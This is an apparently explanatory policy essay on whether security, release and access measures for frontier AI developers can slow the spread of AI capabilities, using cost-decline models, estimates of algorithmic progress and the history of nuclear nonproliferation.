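# Can policy recommendations for frontier AI developers limit the spread of AI capabilities to states and private actors?

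## The recommendations, the ways capabilities spread, and what would count as success

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models that are among the most capable available at the time. The leading ones, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are close behind. Governments, researchers and the companies themselves have recommended ways for these developers to secure, test, restrict or delay their models. One aim is to limit proliferation, the spread of an AI capability to actors who did not have it. A state weapons programme or a criminal group might want a model that finds flaws in software or gives expert help with a pathogen, and the recommendations aim to deny them access or at least delay it.

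These recommendations may not limit the spread of AI capabilities, because a government can bind only the people and companies within its reach. The US government can instruct a company in San Francisco but not a ministry in Beijing, New Delhi or Pyongyang, and a private developer who dislikes a rule may ignore it or move. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the fullest version of this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that many organisations already share their complete code, data and training methods, and that even the high cost of training a leading model is insignificant for a state. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering that cost. In a later essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they add that nuclear weapons depend on enriched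 uranium, a physical bottleneck, and that AI has no equivalent. Because states can match the frontier within months, they argue, restriction can delay the spread by only about a few months, and governments should put their effort into defences that work no matter who holds the capability.

Withholding a model can also delay defenders, which strengthens the objection. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding delays only those actors who have no other way to get something comparable. A state agency may have several other ways, while the volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software may have none. If the agency finds a substitute sooner than the volunteer does, the restriction delays the defender longer than the attacker.

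But a state outside a government's jurisdiction can still depend on things inside it. North Korea, for example, is not subject to American law, but it may still need something that an American company holds. How much it needs depends on how it tries to get the capability.

### How an actor gets a capability

To produce a frontier model, a developer needs compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips such as GPUs), data, methods and skilled staff. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without the data, the methods or the staff. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but that a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. The weights of the top freely downloadable models take up about one terabyte, which fits on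 a portable drive.

An actor can acquire AI capabilities in four ways. It can build its own model, which takes all four ingredients. It can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This takes much less compute but requires a large supply of outputs. It can obtain a model's weights, either because the developer published them for anyone to download (an open-weight model) or because someone stole them. Or it can pay for access to a model that stays on the developer's servers, if necessary through an intermediary who hides the real customer.

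Distillation, theft and paid access all depend on a model that someone else built. If an American company built it, a rule on that company can slow a North Korean programme even though the rule doesn't bind North Korea. But the rule has no effect if a Chinese company has already published the weights of a model that is good enough for the programme's purpose.

Commey's model shows how much closing a single route might be worth. Suppose that each route opens to an actor at a random moment, with a constant rate per year. The actor needs only whichever opens soonest, so the rates add, and the average wait is one divided by their sum:

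λ = λ(build) + λ(copy) + λ(weights) + λ(pay), average wait = 1/λ

Commey's baseline sets the sum for sophisticated adversaries at 0.95 a year, which makes the average wait about 12.6 months. That number is an assumption, used here for illustration. If theft supplied 0.35 of the 0.95, perfect security would leave 0.60 and lengthen the wait to 20 months. If the adversary could mostly manage alone, with building supplying 0.90, closing every other route would add only about three weeks. The sceptic is in effect claiming that China resembles the second case. The sum also treats the routes as independent, but they probably are not, because a laboratory that studies and distils a foreign model learns to build better ones. Closing off copying would therefore slow building too, and the simple addition understates the gain to that extent.

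### Matching measures to routes

A developer measure is a rule or recommendation that applies to the company making the model. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives a typical list for limiting proliferation: protect the weights and methods, give a limited set of users controlled access, and restrict the open release of models with high-risk abilities. It also proposes models that run only on particular hardware and models that resist further training by whoever obtains them. Other common measures are staged release (giving a new model to selected users before the public), testing before release, and licensing.

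| Developer measure | Route it could close | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Theft of weights | Building, copying, paid access, other firms' open models |
| Withholding open release | Download of published weights | Open models from developers who do not comply |
| Screening customers | Paid access, and copying, which needs outputs | Resellers and false identities |
| Keeping methods secret | Building, by making it slower and dearer | Rediscovery, published research, staff who change employer |
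| Staged release | Paid access and copying, until general release | Everything afterwards |
| Pre-release testing | None directly; results show which models need the other measures | All four routes |
| Licensing | Any route, by making other measures compulsory | Developers outside the licensing state |

The measures differ in how easily a developer can correct a mistake. A company can suspend a customer it should never have accepted, but it cannot recall model weights it has released. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats open-weight release as irreversible because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or see how people use it. Barnett likewise rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to undo. Secrecy about methods falls somewhere between these cases. A developer cannot make a leaked idea secret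 again, but according to Barnett, relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, which makes it harder for a government to recruit them into a hidden programme unnoticed.

The table omits chip export controls because they bind chipmakers and data-centre operators, not AI developers. They are supplier controls, which restrict selling or renting out an input that others need. They target foreign programmes that want to train their own models or run many copies of someone else's, which is roughly the activity that developer measures affect least. *AI as Normal Technology* groups export controls, licences and bans on open weights under "nonproliferation". This is reasonable for an argument about the general mindset, but risky as a guide to evidence, because chip controls could succeed where customer screening fails, or the reverse.

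### Advice, promises and law

A company can ignore a recommendation without penalty. A voluntary commitment is a public promise, so breaking it damages the company's reputation and perhaps its relationship with a government. Binding law adds an obligation that a court or regulator can enforce. The same measure can pass through all three stages, as company safety frameworks have.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the developer will do when a model approaches them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write such policies, and four more joined later. By the time METR released *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published theirs. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers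 to write, publish and comply with a framework.

All twelve policies contain safeguards on how people may use a deployed model, eleven cover the security of weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. How far the security measures limit proliferation to states depends on which attackers they are meant to stop. In the excerpts that METR collected, xAI claims protection against "a motivated non-state actor". Microsoft's standard for high-risk models covers most cybercrime groups and insiders. Anthropic's covered state-sponsored hackers only where they used broad, untargeted techniques. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, describes levels of security that would withstand state-backed theft, and Google DeepMind recommends its level 4 for models that could automate AI research, but warns that the whole field must adopt it. The companies therefore mostly make their firmest promises about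 thieves weaker than the intelligence services that the sceptic has in mind. Unusually, xAI's policy also names distillation as a route for proliferation and includes measures against large-scale extraction of its models' reasoning.

Competition limits what a company will promise alone. Anthropic (2026) describes its policy as a voluntary framework, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, opens with recommendations for the whole industry. The February version was the first to separate these from Anthropic's own commitments. GovAI's analysis of that version, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explains that Anthropic will try to advance the recommendations but is bound unconditionally only by its own list. Some of the recommendations were previously commitments that Anthropic made regardless of what its rivals did. The reasoning resembles the sceptic's argument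 about countries, in that restraint by one developer achieves little if others carry on.

The US government has so far kept its measures voluntary. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2 June 2026) requires officials to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Under the order, none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. As designed, this scheme of testing and staged release postpones paid access and copying by weeks.

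Officials briefed leading companies on the resulting framework on 4 August and decided against publishing it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites people familiar with the process who say the framework covers only closed models. Open-weight models appear to fall outside it, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. If that is right, the framework does not address the way capabilities spread that is hardest to stop. "Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies to take part, since the government running the process also buys from them and regulates them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime".

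On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The term means AI in general here, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, note. The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use
- an internal team that checks those controls
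- an external auditor
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* finds no penalties or supervising agency in it, though the text allows that legislation may follow. A meeting on 3 December added deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement, under which each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting technical controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their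 work.

The four layers concern whether a model behaves as its maker intends and whether the maker would notice if it didn't. They include no specific promise to protect weights from theft, turn away customers or withhold an open release. An auditor might well examine these, but a company could meet every deadline in the Accord without restricting any of the four routes by which capabilities spread.

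### Four measures of success

Whether any of this "works" depends on the yardstick, and there are at least four in play.

Kapoor and Narayanan measure success in months of delay. Some lag between one group of developers reaching a level of capability and another reaching it would exist without any policy, so a policy should be credited only with the months it adds. The value of those months depends on how people use them. The policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, when defences can be built. A three-month delay is worth having only if organisations such as hospitals and power companies use it to repair their software.

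A measure can also succeed by keeping out many small groups, even if it hardly delays a strong actor such as China. By Commey's arithmetic, with the baseline rate of 0.95, a sophisticated adversary has a 61 per cent chance of finding a substitute within a year, so an open release today raises its expected capability at that date by only 39 per cent of what the model offers. An opportunistic criminal with almost no other route to the capability gains nearly all of what the model offers.

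An actor may have a model's weights but lack the chips to use it at scale. A few GPUs can run one copy, but a state that wants to search every foreign power grid for weaknesses, or to replace a research staff, needs thousands of copies running at once. For such uses, controls on chip suppliers may matter more than anything the developer does. Commey's model treats access as all or nothing, so it does not capture the difference between running one copy and running thousands.

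The last measure of success is the level of capability denied. A government can try to keep foreign programmes behind the best models at any given time, or it can adopt a fixed-capability target and try to deny certain actors a specific ability, such as designing a pathogen. A fixed target gets harder to meet over time. Barnett cites estimates that improving methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a training run that needs 10,000 GPUs today would need about 3,300 a year from now at the slow end of the range, and fewer than 200 at the fast end.

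## Formal models: how fast a capability becomes affordable

Matching any given AI model costs less every year, but training the best one costs more, because leading developers put their savings into larger training runs. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Better chips have offset only part of that growth, so training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) projects that, on that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

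A follower who only wants to match an existing model benefits from better chips and algorithms without paying for a larger training run. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give the example of an image classifier with 93 per cent accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Suppose that training a frontier model costs $1 billion today, that the cost of matching it falls threefold a year, and that the cost of training the best model grows 3.5-fold a year. In two years, a follower could match today's model for about $110 million, while the best model of that time would cost about $12 billion.

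Pilz, Heim and Brown turned this pattern into a formal model. Money i buys compute at a rate that depends on hardware, H, and algorithms, A, turn the compute into performance p:

p = A(H(i))

As H and A improve over time, a given level of performance costs less (the access effect), and a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect). A large investor therefore reaches a dangerous capability first, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual. By then, the same improvements have given the large investor even more capable systems, so it keeps its lead.

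The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from efficiency gains, and that actors use only models they trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. Leaders raise their spending faster than others and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead. Others can avoid the cost of training by using published or stolen weights. A lead also shrinks if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute no longer helps much.

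### How fast the cost falls

Two rates determine how quickly a follower's costs fall. The better known is the rate at which computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent interval of 36 to 66 per cent. The estimate uses the chips' theoretical peak speeds and the prices ordinary buyers pay, so anyone who has to smuggle chips would get less performance per dollar.

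The other rate is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Estimates vary greatly. A widely cited 2024 study put it at about 3× a year for 2012 to 2023, counting only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2–6×. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling of efficiency every 4.5 months, or about 6× a year. Direct comparisons of individual models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave a median of about 10×, with single comparisons ranging from 2× to 400×.

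Proliferation depends on how fast followers catch up, which may be faster than progress at the frontier because followers can distil stronger models. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured this rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several benchmark scores, Scher tracked the least training compute that had been enough to reach it. The median fall was 16× a year, and a weighted average gave almost 60×. One score level implied a fall of about 30,000× a year, a sign that each trend line rests on few models. A commenter on Scher's post objected that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, shift compute from training to use. The commenter still forecast a fall of roughly 13× over the following year.

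Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 50×. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and suggests that much of the gain probably comes from better training data.

A small developer may also gain less than these averages imply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retested a decade of innovations on small models. The 2024 study had credited algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but at small scale they could account for less than 100-fold. Most of the remainder seemed to come from two changes that save more as training runs get larger: the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data. This conclusion rests on extrapolating across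 about five orders of magnitude of compute. If it holds, costs should fall more slowly as a capability comes within reach of smaller machines.

### When a fixed capability arrives

Let C be today's cost of training a model with some capability, B the budget of an actor who wants it, and f the factor by which the cost falls each year. After t years the cost is C divided by f to the power t. The actor can afford it once that figure has dropped to B, which gives

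t = ln(C/B) / ln f

For example, if C = $1 billion, B = $10 million and f = 3, the cost has to fall a hundredfold, which takes 4.2 years. If a supplier control makes chips so scarce that the budget buys only a tenth as much computing, the cost has to fall another tenfold, which adds 2.1 years.

An f of 3 is near the slow end of current estimates. It is roughly what results from multiplying the 49 per cent yearly gain in chips by the lowest algorithmic rate in Epoch AI's interval. Faster rates shorten both the wait and the extra delay:

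| Algorithmic progress per year | f, including chips | Wait for the $10 million actor | Added by a tenfold cut in what the budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 3.0 | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 3× (the 2024 study) | 4.5 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 14.9 | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 50× (high end of Epoch AI's interval) | 74.5 | 1.1 years | 6 months |

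Because the delay is logarithmic, each further tenfold cut adds the same number of months, however hard it was to achieve. A control produces even this delay only if it stays in force.

Chip controls reduce what B can buy, and they also lower f if they deny an actor each new generation of chips. Lowering f from 3 to 2 lengthens the wait in the example from 4.2 to 6.6 years. Developers can lower f for outsiders by keeping methods secret. If secrecy lowered f from 3 to 2.5, the wait would grow by about 10 months. Developers can also lower f by preventing distillation, since distilled models account for some of the measured fall in costs.

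### The fastest route sets the date

The formula gives the date for an actor who trains a model. The actual arrival time is the minimum over every available route:

T = min(T(build), T(copy), T(weights), T(pay))

Closing the fastest route therefore delays an actor only until the next fastest opens, and closing any other route causes no delay. Consider again the actor with $10 million and f = 3. Suppose that safeguards prevent paying customers from using the dangerous capability, that thieves could obtain the weights in 2 months, that distillation cuts the cost of training fivefold, and that some developer publishes an equally capable open-weight model after 4 months. (Epoch AI has also measured an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026.)

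| Route (illustrative) | Opens after | Opens after, if the budget buys a tenth as much computing |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | 2 months | 2 months |
| Another developer's open-weight release | 4 months | 4 months |
| Distillation | 33 months | 58 months |
| Building unaided | 50 months | 75 months |

Perfect security at the first developer delays the actor by 2 months. A domestic ban on open releases adds no further delay if the published model comes from abroad. But if security held and nobody anywhere published such a model, the actor would not get the capability until month 33. The chip control would then add another 25 months, although it added nothing while the actor could steal or download the weights. Evaluating each measure separately can therefore make all of them look useless, even when together they would delay the actor by years.

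The table assumes known dates. In Commey's version, where the dates are random, closing a slower route still helps a little because that route sometimes opens first. Neither version accounts for how chip controls limit the number of copies an actor runs.

### The lag behind a moving frontier

A different formula applies to an actor who wants to match the current best model. Researchers combine growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency into a single measure, effective compute, which is the amount of raw computing that would give the same result without better algorithms. Let g be its yearly growth at the frontier and R the leader's advantage over the follower, with both growing at the same rate. The follower reaches the leader's present level after L years, when its own effective compute has grown R-fold:

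g^L = R, so L = ln R / ln g

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates g at about 10 by multiplying yearly gains of 1.5× from hardware, 2.5× from investment and 3× from algorithms, and rounding down. At that rate, a leader with ten times the follower's compute would be one year ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts g above 30 when it includes improvements made after pre-training, which shortens the lag to about 8 months. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure of 5× yearly growth in training compute by its best guess of 10× for algorithms gives a g of 50 and a lag of 7 months.

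This lag lasts as long as the leader keeps its advantage in compute, whereas the wait for a fixed capability eventually ends. But lengthening the lag requires a much larger advantage. At g = 10, doubling it from one year to two requires a hundredfold advantage instead of a tenfold one.

If the follower can copy, the leader's effective advantage is also smaller than the ratio of their chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute might close the gap. It finds little reason to expect them to out-invent the leaders, and notes that discoveries leak in both directions. Distillation, however, favours the follower and may narrow the gap several-fold. If it cut R from 10 to 3.3, the lag at g = 10 would fall from 12 months to about 6. Even a company that learned a rival's methods on the day of release would still have to complete its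 own training run, which might take three months.

### The nonproliferation proposal and Toner's reply

The most developed case for restricting access comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They compare AI chips to enriched uranium and propose controls of three kinds:

- **Compute security.** Sellers of high-end chips would need a licence that names the recipient, owners would report resales and relocations, and inspectors would check that the chips were where the records placed them. Firmware could make a chip shut down if someone moved it to a forbidden country.
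- **Information security.** Developers would protect weights and research ideas against well-resourced terrorist groups and disloyal employees. An international agreement would forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model with the skill of an expert virologist.
- **AI safeguards.** Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and comes out, and verify customers who need sensitive abilities for legitimate research. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would bear part of the liability for catastrophic misuse.

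Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are leading advocates of AI nonproliferation, but they don't claim that it would stop a Chinese state programme. They aim these controls at terrorists and "small pariah states", a description that fits North Korea much better than China. They call security that could withstand a superpower implausible, because it would take years and drive away the foreign researchers on whom American companies depend. To restrain superpowers, they rely on deterrence, with each side threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance.

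In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that misuse is a danger but rejects trying to deny access indefinitely. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as keeping terrorists from getting help with smallpox, because the cost of frontier AI rises while the cost of any fixed capability falls sharply. To show how this differs from the nuclear case, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough, so that inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. Toner thinks chip controls are useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement but could realistically limit who builds the giant clusters that frontier training needs. Toner does support short delays, because they lengthen the "adaptation buffer", the time society has to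 prepare before a capability becomes widely available.

The arrival formula supports the argument about fixed capabilities. At f = 3, a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4.1 million in five years and $17,000 in ten. To keep the model unaffordable to the $10 million actor for the whole decade, controls would have to cut what that actor's money buys by a factor of almost 600. At f = 10, the cost would fall to $10,000 within five years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the same point about inspectors, who would have to monitor ever smaller clusters.

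How soon denial fails depends on the actor as well as on f. A group with $100,000 would wait 8.4 years at f = 3 before it could train the billion-dollar model, which is longer than Toner's argument suggests. It is unlikely to wait that long, because someone richer will probably publish an equivalent first. If the poorest developer willing to publish one has $100 million, that developer can afford the training run after 2.1 years, and the group can then download the model whatever its own budget. The proposed ban on publishing expert-virologist models therefore targets the way such a group would probably get one. But the ban has to bind every developer who can afford to train such a model, and falling costs increase their number each year.

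The lag formula also supports Toner for frontier targets, though the benefit is modest. A tenfold compute advantage keeps a follower 7 to 12 months behind at the growth rates above. A government that wanted a two-year lead at g = 50 would need a 2,500-fold advantage. Controls also fail if the follower expands its computing faster than the leader does, whether by making chips, smuggling them or renting them abroad.

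### What the formulas leave out

The cost C covers only training, but models also cost money to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score is falling too, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The price of running the best models rises by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because they are larger and reason for longer. An actor may therefore be able to afford a frontier model's weights well before it can afford to use the model heavily. This favours the defenders for a time, but the cost of running a model with a fixed capability soon falls too low to matter.

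C also leaves out most of what a developer must learn to train a model. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large training run is a difficult engineering task, so a state with enough chips may still fail because it lacks people who have done it before. Much of that skill is tacit, and engineers learn it by running experiments and take it with them when they change jobs. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data. If better data explains much of the measured progress, f is lower than the published estimates for an outsider who can't obtain or imitate that data. *Sovereign by necessity?* claims that a determined state can always build last year's model. This is plausible for a state with experienced researchers and a supply of chips, but the falling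 cost of compute doesn't establish it for other states.

Both formulas also assume constant growth rates, which may stop being reasonable as AI takes over more AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a loop in which better AI speeds up the research that improves it. Without additional chips or researchers, the loop sustains itself only if the range of research tasks AI can do and the work it does per unit of computing both grow quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. The rate of efficiency progress, which is also highly uncertain in f, accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty. The model ignores shortages of computing for experiments and training. Epoch AI expects those shortages to slow the loop substantially and leans towards thinking an intelligence explosion will not happen.

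Faster research would shorten the wait for a fixed capability if the new methods spread. If the leading developers kept the methods to themselves, f would rise much less for everyone else, and R would grow because the leaders could run more AI researchers on their larger stock of chips. Barnett warns that a model able to automate research could drive rapid progress without another large training run. A rival that stole the weights could immediately start using the model to improve its own methods, limited mainly by how many copies its chips could run.

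## The nuclear record: secrecy laws, supplier controls and states' own choices

The arrival formula gives the date when an actor can afford a capability and assumes that the actor then acquires it. But most states that could have built nuclear weapons never did. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads the nuclear programme of the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that nine states have them today and about two dozen keep some of the technical means as a hedge. The nuclear record therefore offers evidence on how long controls can delay a state that wants a weapon, and on why some states don't want one.

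The hardest part of making a first nuclear weapon is usually obtaining the explosive material. A state can enrich uranium, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235, typically by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges. Alternatively, it can run a reactor and reprocess the used fuel, extracting plutonium chemically. Both methods need specialised plants, and most controls focus on those plants and their equipment.

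### The parts of the regime

Diplomats call the whole collection of controls the nonproliferation regime. Its parts differ in what they do and in whose cooperation they need.

| Part | What it does | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| National secrecy law | Keeps designs and data from foreigners | One government's |
| Export controls | Restrict sales of materials and equipment | Every capable supplier's |
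| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Commits members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them | The state that gives up the option |
| Inspections ("safeguards") | Check that civilian material stays in civilian use | The inspected state's |
| Alliance guarantees | Offer protection in place of a national weapon | The protector's and the ally's |
| Sanctions | Raise the price of a weapons programme | The countries that the target depends on |
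| Military force | Destroys plants | The attacker's alone |

Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to pass on the technology, and the rest agreed not to acquire weapons. In return, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament, with no deadline, and members were to help one another with peaceful nuclear technology. France, China, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil stayed out at first. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, meaning that it was more a signal than a barrier.

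The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Under a basic agreement, inspectors check the materials and facilities a state declares, so they can miss a hidden plant. In the 1990s the agency found that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had a covert weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more data and faster access, but only in the about 140 states that have accepted it. The treaty also allows enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, so a member can come close to building a weapon without breaking any rule.

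Even so, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, as the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* Only North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty.

Export controls became an international system after 1974, when the main exporters began to coordinate in what is now the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines are voluntary, and each member writes them into its own law. Alliance guarantees are older than this system. The United States protected allies in Europe and Asia that gave up the option of a bomb, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its allies. States have also backed these measures with sanctions and force. The UN has authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel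 bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

### Secrecy at home: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

American secrecy law was the first of these measures and is the clearest test of what one country can do with domestic rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, or McMahon Act, put nuclear materials under government ownership and made information about weapons design and production secret by default. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The Act also banned sharing the information with allies, which ended most of the collaboration with Britain. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to continue the collaboration after the war.

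The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. A US intelligence report earlier that year had given 1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most likely. Spies account for part of the error. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had given Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, before the Act became law, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design.

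Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, less than six years after a small group of ministers decided in January 1947 to build one. The cut-off probably delayed British scientists, who had to reconstruct work that the Americans had already finished, but nobody can say by how much, because post-war shortages also slowed the programme. The Act also gave ministers one more reason to want an independent weapon, since they could no longer count on American cooperation. In 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb, Congress amended the law and the two countries resumed sharing designs.

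American law also did not bind other suppliers, and the next nuclear states learned largely from them. Matthew Kroenig traces this assistance in *Importing the Bomb* (2009). Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union gave China key components for enrichment and reprocessing plants and trained its technicians, and China tested in 1964. Over roughly the same years France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, supplied a weapon design and let Israelis watch French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. In the 1980s China in turn gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a bomb design.

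These suppliers had strategic reasons to help. In related research, Kroenig finds that a state is more likely to provide help when it shares an enemy with the recipient, when it is too weak to control the recipient, and when superpowers have little leverage over the supplier itself. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb, but by the time its intelligence agencies understood how far the programme had advanced, it had few ways left to stop it.

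### India's test and the suppliers' agreement

India showed that a state could build a nuclear explosive with help meant for civilian use. Canada supplied a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India then built its own plant to extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and in May 1974 it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. India had never joined the NPT, so it broke no treaty obligation, and it argued that a peaceful explosion was consistent with its promises to Canada and the United States.

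The exporters realised that any one of them could undo the others' restraint. They agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would export only under IAEA safeguards. They also met in London to set common guidelines, and these meetings began the Nuclear Suppliers Group. NPT membership rose from 46 to 91 countries by 1975. In Robichaud's account, the regime acquired legal and practical barriers in this period that made building a bomb slower, riskier and more expensive.

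The controls came too late to deny India a bomb, since it already had the reactor, the reprocessing plant and the people, but they did restrict its civilian nuclear industry. From 1992 the group's members would sell nuclear goods only to states that put all their nuclear facilities under safeguards, which India refused to do. India tested weapons openly in 1998. In 2008 the group, which had formed in response to an earlier Indian test, made its largest exception by exempting India from the rule. The United States had pressed for the exemption because it wanted India as a strategic partner, and other suppliers wanted India's market. India agreed to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and keep to its voluntary halt in testing, but it kept its arsenal.

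### The Khan network

Pakistan's programme began with theft by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs and lists of suppliers home. A Dutch court convicted him in absentia in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the summons had not been properly served. Pakistan meanwhile bought components from European firms, often parts too ordinary for the export lists to cover.

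Building a bomb was still difficult for Pakistan after it had stolen designs. Kroenig reports that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its enrichment plant was fully working, and that Pakistan would have struggled to design its type of bomb without Chinese drawings. Pakistan assembled its first weapon in about 1990, some fifteen years after Khan returned home.

From 1987 to 2002, Khan's network sold the technology on to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Private businesspeople did much of the work. Traders in Dubai arranged shipments, and a factory in Malaysia made centrifuge parts. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010. How much Pakistan's leaders knew is still in dispute, but Kroenig counts the sales as assistance from the Pakistani state.

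The network is the best evidence that people and countries outside a supplier agreement can make it fail, though its results were mixed. Libya bought centrifuge components and a weapon design but had assembled only a few small groups of machines when it gave up the programme in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a shipment on its way there. Iran built a large enrichment industry from the designs but still had no weapon more than thirty years after the first sales. Having the parts did not give buyers the practical skill to run thousands of centrifuges together. In 2004 the UN Security Council responded to the network by requiring every state to pass laws against private trafficking in such weapons, because a strict law in the Netherlands achieves little if a factory in a country without one can fill the same order.

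### North Korea leaves, South Korea and Taiwan stop

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and began extracting plutonium in secret. After inspectors found discrepancies in its declarations, it threatened to leave the treaty. In the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States offered fuel oil and two power reactors in exchange for a freeze on the plutonium programme. The freeze lasted eight years, a longer delay than anyone can confidently credit to the Atomic Energy Act. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused North Korea in 2002 of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

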